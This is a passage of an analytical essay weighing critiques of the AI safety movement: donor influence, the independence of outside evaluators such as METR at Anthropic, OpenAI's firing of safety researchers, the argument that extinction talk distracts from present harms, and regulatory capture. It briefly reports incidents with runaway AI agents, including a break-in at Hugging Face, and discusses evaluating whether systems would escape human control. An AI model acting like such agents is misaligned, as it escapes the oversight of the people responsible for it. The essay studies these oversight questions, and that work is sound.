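The public might be no more cautious than the experts. A citizens' panel might decide that the danger is remote and that cheap electricity matters more. Its decision would still meet the objection about legitimacy, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

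The post is the main source for the charge that money silenced critics. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. She also wrote that senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures could cost a researcher funding from effective altruists. By her account, some effective altruists read the draft carefully and improved it, while others accused the pair of bad intentions and poor scholarship. She didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, but thought that a field where people had them was not free.

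Effective altruists often reply that they welcome criticism, and in 2022 some of them offered $100,000 in prizes for it. Cremer and Kemp also managed to publish their paper despite the pressure, and researchers in the field later included it in an anthology. But they were unusually willing to fall out with people, and nobody can count the papers that more cautious researchers decided not to write. Prizes for criticism do little to reassure researchers whose salaries for the next three years depend on the funder they would be criticizing.

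### Building a field and staffing a government

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues studied how the AI safety field recruits people and sustains itself. An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They examined four sources of these habits in AI safety: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

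They argue that the four reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from a group that shares the forum's assumptions, enter a contest that rewards work based on those assumptions, and then publish research that forecasters cite. Members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their views may look like a consensus among separate institutions.

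The study describes well how agreement can grow without anybody enforcing it, but it is qualitative and covers only one community. Economists also have shared forums, prizes and graduate schools, so without a comparison it's hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young and small. We also can't judge from the study whether the community's conclusions are wrong.

Some of the community's members went into government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the House and Senate committees most involved in writing AI rules. These offices got expert staff for free. Critics objected that a private donor with strong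 views about AI was paying people who advised on AI law, and feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to extinction risks and away from present harms.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the two organisations were separate. He said that Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

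If that is right, no donor picked each adviser by hand. But a donor could still have a subtler influence by choosing which subject gets free staff. An office with two fellows on AI and none on housing will probably do more about AI. Politico's reporting established access, but establishing an effect would take further evidence, such as a clause that a fellow wrote or a comparison with offices that had no fellow.

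Like donors worried about extinction, technology companies have funded congressional AI fellows. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were helping to pay for fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies therefore didn't need AI risk groups to place people in congressional offices. Cremer and Kemp name the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a think tank that passes existential risk scholars' advice to the British government.

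### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026 the most important question about control was who could see the evidence. Outside researchers can test a released chatbot, but they can't see how the company trained it or what went wrong during training. After incidents with runaway agents that summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies.

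Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access much like that of employees. It stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

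*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and quotes its disclosure that some of them "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". He argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would have to step aside.

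METR has said it takes no funding from the leading laboratories, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives examples of the personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Defenders say that the field has always been small and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judge their models. Both points are fair, but a small field in which people from the laboratories judge the laboratories' models is also the problem Gyges describes.

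METR's work at Anthropic gives some evidence of how independent METR is in practice. From August to October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

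METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic had set a threshold for research acceleration that was meant to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". 杨 reports a smaller disagreement over the same risk report, which put one acceleration figure at less than double. METR calculated a figure of about 1.97 from Anthropic's internal numbers and thought "about double" would have been a fairer description. It published all this while Anthropic was trying to sell shares. One of METR's assessors turned out to have received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR had colleagues without a conflict of interest check the work, and it tightened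 its rules.

That independence also has clear limits. For this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms describe. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take the reasons for METR's conclusions largely on trust.

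A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not hand over the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's two reasons are hard to separate. Withholding information that would help a rival make dangerous progress also keeps Anthropic ahead of that rival. Even if the safety reason is sincere, secrecy would still protect an incumbent. This is better evidence for the critique's claim about effects than anything in the history of donations, because here Anthropic uses a warning about AI directly as a reason to withhold evidence from an elected committee.

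Better access may not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. AI evaluators have to rely on judgement, unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against known rules. If the evidence is also secret, other researchers can't check that judgement or learn how to improve on it.

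### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised the same problem for employees. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang helped lead the work of setting out the case that a system is safe, and had earlier led a team at the British government's institute.

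In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers handled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called it a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

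The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that his job was to communicate with METR and that he was told he was fired for how he did it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations while this one was under way, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case was unrelated to outside evaluators. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked to lose the access when she no longer needed it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

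Outsiders can't settle this, since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the letter comes from people defending their reputations. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because a company can sincerely enforce a rule about confidential information and still frighten everyone whose work involves talking to outsiders, especially if the rule was unclear. The three say this has happened among their former colleagues. They don't say how many employees are frightened, but that number would be hard to establish if those employees are afraid to speak.

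According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slower AI development, before the dismissals. This is evidence against the idea that company money buys agreement. The dismissals may also matter more than they would at another company, because OpenAI had an open culture to lose.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR. They asked the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Independent evaluators don't depend on OpenAI for their salaries, so they can criticise it at less risk than Korbak and his colleagues could, but they can study its unreleased systems only while OpenAI gives them access.

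## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The last step in the critique is the claim that talk of extinction pushes other complaints about AI aside. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main objections. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for stronger AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of what the rules should be.

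AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, published a fuller version of this argument in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to how longtermists rank them. They argue that once almost endless future generations count, a discriminatory hiring program can never come first, however many people it hurts. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

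Loi and colleagues also think this ranking suits AI companies. Either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it escapes control and profits no longer matter. Neither possibility costs a company money next year, whereas a privacy rule might. They add that money and staff have followed the ranking. Their example is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

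The objection to that ranking is a good one against strict longtermists but, as Brennan noted, not against people who fear for those alive today. The Heinrich example, like Politico's reporting on the Horizon fellows, shows access but doesn't show that the access had an effect.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls the existential risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He argues that it directs money and policy attention to machines that nobody can regulate because they don't exist. It also lets the dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, he says, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

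El Louadi calls all three consequences observable, but his data are about the cost and pace of AI progress. He doesn't identify any budget that was moved or antitrust case that was dropped. His division between observable and speculative risks also became dated within a year. In November 2025 he listed AI that improves itself as speculative and unobserved. By October 2026 METR was measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work on its own models. Evaluators can now study early stages of a risk he called science fiction, although people still direct that work and it isn't the runaway process he rejected.

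### The argument in numbered steps

Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, noticed that critics made the distraction argument mainly in interviews and opinion pieces. They rebuilt it so that each part could be examined:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - a. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
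   - c. AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
   - d. Political leaders aim their bills at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter and would like this argument to fail. Readers can still check the paper's reasons themselves.

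Swoboda and colleagues agree that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does, since it excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, so technology executives probably owe their prominence to money and power they already had.

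They find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future (1c). When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. On legislation (1d), they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

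They reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum. Someone who starts reading about one danger from AI may go on to read about others. But they concede some trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control, so a laboratory with one spare team has to choose between the two problems.

The reply about investment is convincing. The reply about executives is weaker, because talk of extinction could add to power that companies already had. The Gemini case is weaker still, because Google was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company can apologise for a faulty product while telling legislators to concentrate on future AI. The paper's conclusion that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported" is fair, but better evidence could still support it.

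Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, had given a simpler answer to the editorial a few weeks after it appeared. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the time, and Price had been its academic director. Their answer works for a person reading the news, but less well for a parliamentary committee with only six hearings left before the summer.

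### Four things that could lose out

Much of the disagreement comes from using "distraction" to mean several different losses. Talk of extinction could reduce public concern about present harms, press coverage of them, laws against them or funding for research on them, and each of these effects would need its own evidence.

| What could lose out | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction then worry less about bias or job losses than people who didn't |
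| Media coverage | Stories about present harms fall below their expected level when stories about extinction increase |
| Legislation | Lawmakers drop, delay or weaken bills on present harms because they have taken up catastrophic risk |
| Research money | Funders move grants from present harms to existential risk, or would otherwise have spent the new money on present harms |

Growth in any item in the table doesn't by itself show whether talk of extinction held it back. If newspapers print twice as many stories about biased algorithms as they did in 2022, they might have printed three times as many without the extinction stories. Public concern is the best-studied item because experiments can avoid this problem by comparing people who differ only in what they have read.

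### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants were split into four groups. One read about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductions, while the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

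Participants then rated statements about AI. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI could cause a given outcome. They worried that this question mixed up two judgments, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the effect would be negative.

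| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would they be? | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
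| How significant would they be? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Only one of the seven effects is negative. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger June experiment, ratings on the same question were slightly higher among people who had read about extinction. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. The only clear effect was in February, when reading about extinction made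 people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm too.

Regardless of what they had read, participants in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

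The experiments are limited even as studies of the public. Participants answered after reading five headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader might see hundreds over several years. They were also volunteers on a paid survey site, balanced for gender and ideology but not a random sample of either country.

A bigger limit is that participants can rate extinction, bias and unemployment all ten out of ten, while lawmakers and funders have to divide limited time and money among them. Lawmakers and funders also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and colleagues, who weren't part of the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

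A more recent survey did force people to choose, though for a different purpose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24. The paper also reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

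This is evidence against the idea that extinction stories captivate the public and crowd out other concerns. The study didn't test whether hearing about extinction weakens interest in jobs, but it did find that jobs take priority when the two compete. That gives campaigners a reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues count themselves among the people moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, yet they recommend talking to the public about work and children instead. A critic might object that this uses workers' worries to build support for somebody else's priorities. That objection would be about candour rather than distraction, since workers' worries would be getting more attention.

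### Newspapers and grants

Press coverage offers little support for the distraction argument. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news articles from six regions. In Europe, 52.2 per cent of the articles on AI risks dealt with risks to society, 34.3 per cent with legal risks and risks to rights, and 9.0 per cent with existential risks. Europe and the Middle East had the highest shares of articles on existential risks. With cognitive risks (16.0 per cent) and content safety (11.5 per cent) included, the European figures add up to well over 100 per cent, so some articles must have covered more than one kind of risk. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to one kind of risk drives out attention to another.

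Changes over time fit this picture. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release, though some of that language could refer to any danger. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) separates short-term from long-term risks in Sweden's press debate, and found that articles about short-term risks increased most, while articles about long-term risks increased more modestly. These studies count articles. They don't measure whether articles about extinction were placed more prominently than articles about bias, or what editors would have printed if there had been no talk of extinction.

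Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late 2023 check by Erich Grunewald for evidence about research funding. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, but he complained that both sides asserted their views without looking at evidence. He looked at new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants.

Some of the grants went to the critics. In August 2023, months after the extinction warnings made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years. Its previous grant had been $1 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose by about two-thirds. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, got $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present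 harms.

The search data were more mixed. After allowing for general interest in AI, Grunewald found that when searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright tended to fall and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise by about as much. Most other topics showed no clear effect. He acknowledged that his statistical model was too simple, that grant decisions can take months, and that foundations' priorities may take even longer to change. His findings are now three years old, so they rule out an immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms but not a gradual decline.

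Loi and colleagues suspect that this happens within AI safety itself, where they say work on existential risk receives much of the money that could go to research on emotional manipulation by chatbots. To judge this, we would need to know what the donors would have funded instead. An effective altruist who had never heard of AI risk would probably have bought malaria nets or paid for work on pandemics. In that case, the people who lost out to AI safety would be children in malarial countries rather than researchers on algorithmic bias. A government ministry with a fixed budget for AI research, however, may well have to choose between a laboratory that tests for loss of control and one that tests for discrimination.

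### What lawmakers did

Two studies argue that stories about AI have shaped policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three camps through one text each: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on existential risk, Andreessen's manifesto for acceleration, and DAIR's research philosophy. They find that each camp treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. The institute's remedy is a global "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a transfer of power to the communities that AI harms.

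Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same way of thinking in policy. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into fixed risk categories, as if regulators could know the dangers in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, implying that bigger models are more dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute studies bias and misuse as well as loss of control. President Trump's 2025 order treats regulation as an obstacle in a race for national leadership.

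These comparisons are useful, but they show only resemblances between texts, which Carrico also relied on. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reached policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved. Their examples also fit the distraction argument poorly. They credit critics of present harms with informing the AI Act, and the accelerationists were the camp that gained most under Trump.

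Bareis, Ackerl and Heil go further in *AI going rogue?* (2026), writing that the story of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects", which would mean that early decisions based on it have become hard to reverse. Their examples include a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction. They also mention Bengio's appointment to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft.

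None of these is a lock-in, because a speech isn't binding, a working group can get a new chair, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Bareis and colleagues also say that Thiel and Andreessen helped bring the existential risk agenda into the centre of US policy. This is odd in Andreessen's case, because his manifesto attacks the people who hold that agenda.

The claim about lock-in comes from the paper's introduction, and the study didn't test it. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found that almost none discussed who owns the infrastructure, what limits the supply of chips or what political interventions were possible. The review is good evidence that academic writing on the risk neglects corporate power, but not that legislators do.

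The laws cover both kinds of harm. The AI Act deals mostly with present uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as very large models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, cited that order when he said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracted from present harms. He thought campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but not to prioritise preventing extinction.

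Swoboda and colleagues used Newsom's veto as one of their main pieces of evidence, but he has since signed SB 53, a narrower 2025 law on the most advanced models. A critic can now point to a California law about catastrophe, though it did not replace the state's deepfake laws.

The best evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said, perhaps sensibly, that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions a House of Lords committee that judged fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers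 from more immediate issues.

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms, and what we know of the press points the same way. Laws and grants haven't collapsed either. The claim about institutions remains mostly untested, because statute books don't record bills that nobody had time to draft. Someone could test it by following a few legislatures over several years, recording which AI bills got hearings and asking staff why the others did not. Until then, critics can reasonably suspect that talk of extinction affects how lawmakers and funders divide their time and money, but they shouldn't present this as established.

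## Does AI safety regulation protect the largest companies?

Warnings that AI could cause extinction could help the largest companies even if those warnings drew no attention away from other complaints about AI. Governments that take the warnings seriously may pass safety laws, which large companies can often comply with more easily than small ones can. Critics on the left and the right say AI companies are exploiting this. Several such laws now exist, and the companies took public positions on most of them, so the accusation can be compared with those positions.

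### How a safety rule can help the companies it covers

Regulatory capture can mean that a company gets a rule it wants, as when an airline persuades a government to limit the number of airlines, or that it avoids a rule it doesn't want, as when a mine owner persuades a government not to inspect mines. The economist George Stigler, who started the modern study of capture in 1971, wrote mostly about the first kind, and people who say that AI safety laws protect big companies usually mean that kind too.

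Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described in 1983 how such rules win support. Parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the ban, and the two groups never needed to meet. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from a rule meant to prevent one. We can't tell from the model whether the Baptists are right about the danger.

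When a rule favours big companies, it most often does so through fixed costs. Suppose testing, lawyers and paperwork cost every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns $20 million, and perhaps all of its profit. For a firm that earns $20 billion it is 0.01 per cent, which might be worth paying if the rule drives the smaller firm out of the market. But if the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller firm pays nothing, a firm just over the line pays 0.4 per cent, and the biggest firm still pays its $2 million.

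Exempting small companies doesn't remove every advantage that regulation gives large ones. Customers may prefer a supplier with an audited safety plan, and a later legislature can lower the threshold so that the rules cover smaller companies. A licensing requirement is also more dangerous to newcomers than a reporting duty, because an official who has to approve each new system can delay it for a year, and a start-up may not survive the delay.

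Big companies can gain even from a rule they fought. Technology companies lobbied hard against the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. When it took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent, according to research by the economist Garrett Johnson and two colleagues. They tended to drop small suppliers, and the supplier market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. A company's opposition to a law is good evidence about what it wants but weaker evidence about who will benefit from it.

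### Who has made the charge

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, but investors paid more attention to the licence. Three weeks later Marc Andreessen published an essay that retold Yandle's story with AI chief executives as the bootleggers. He accused them of wanting a government-protected cartel and also counted people paid to spread alarm about AI as bootleggers. Andreessen had a stake too, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that a licence might have shut out.

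Free-market writers have since explained why AI regulation might be especially easy to capture. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that because lawmakers know little about a new technology, possible harms and new controls dominate the agenda, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules to their advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from those with expertise, who in AI are often the dominant companies.

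Vice President J. D. Vance made this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent. That is a sensible question, but it was already becoming a little less relevant. A month later, OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state AI laws.

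In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, admitted he was deeply afraid of what AI might become. Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic had listened to start-ups, preferred a federal standard, and wanted simple rules with a threshold that would protect small companies.

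Clark's answer deals with the compliance-cost argument, at least for the laws Anthropic supported. It doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a start-up may also have to follow state laws on hiring software or chatbots. Those laws don't address catastrophic risk and may have no such threshold. But Anthropic didn't write most of them, and many come from concern about present harms.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 article. He argued that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary networked computing, so governing "AI" would mean controlling much of the digital economy. Companies would have good reason to try to capture powers that broad. His objection is weaker against a law that applies only to a few very large models, as most American safety bills would.

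### What the laws require

The table gives the main laws and bills on catastrophic risk. An "operation" is a single arithmetical step in training a model.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (its rules for general-purpose models) | All makers of such models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy. For the largest, also risk tests, security and incident reports | Duties began in August 2025 |
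| California SB 1047 | Models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly audits, liability for catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
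| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as New York's, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

None of these contains the licence that Altman proposed. The three American laws that passed also put most of their duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue. In Illinois, lesser duties can apply to smaller developers of the most capable models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company training one of those models is probably already spending tens of millions of dollars on computing, so the $2 million in the example above wouldn't determine whether it survived.

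The worry about small firms applies more to the EU's law, which has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. The law makes some allowance for open-source developers and small companies, but a European start-up that trains its own model still has to document it. The extra duties for the largest models depend on the computation used to train them, so they could apply to a new company with plenty of hardware but few sales.

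Another suspicion is that the American fines are too small to deter the largest companies. In Illinois, a first violation can cost a company at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' summary. A $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or up to $600 million for the same company.

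The duties are modest too. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, called it a huge step forward, but he explained its main gap in WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework can pass the audit and release something dangerous.

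Still, these laws have been getting stricter. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports and requires no yearly outside audit. New York then allowed only 72 hours for the reports, and Illinois required annual outside audits. This trend is hard to explain if the companies had captured the whole process.

### What the companies asked for

| Measure | Supported or accepted | Opposed or tried to weaken |
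|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code | OpenAI and the French start-up Mistral lobbied to narrow the Act, and Meta refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk, and Anthropic cautiously after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Trade groups. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead |
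| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had narrowed it | Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The trade group Chamber of Progress. TechNet, another trade group, objected to the audits |
| Overriding state laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, unless adequate federal safeguards replace them |

SB 1047 is the clearest test, because it was the strictest of the American bills and the one most directly inspired by fear of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though it gave them a chance to support safety rules as a barrier against newcomers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it to meet many of the industry's objections. Fortune (2024) reports that the changes dropped a proposed state body to oversee AI models and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones. Anthropic then wrote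 to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

Altman's position moved in the same direction. OpenAI was lobbying to soften the EU's AI law around the time he was asking the Senate to require licences, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". He may have been sincere both times. But his request for licences, the most famous example of an incumbent asking for a barrier to entry, did not lead to one.

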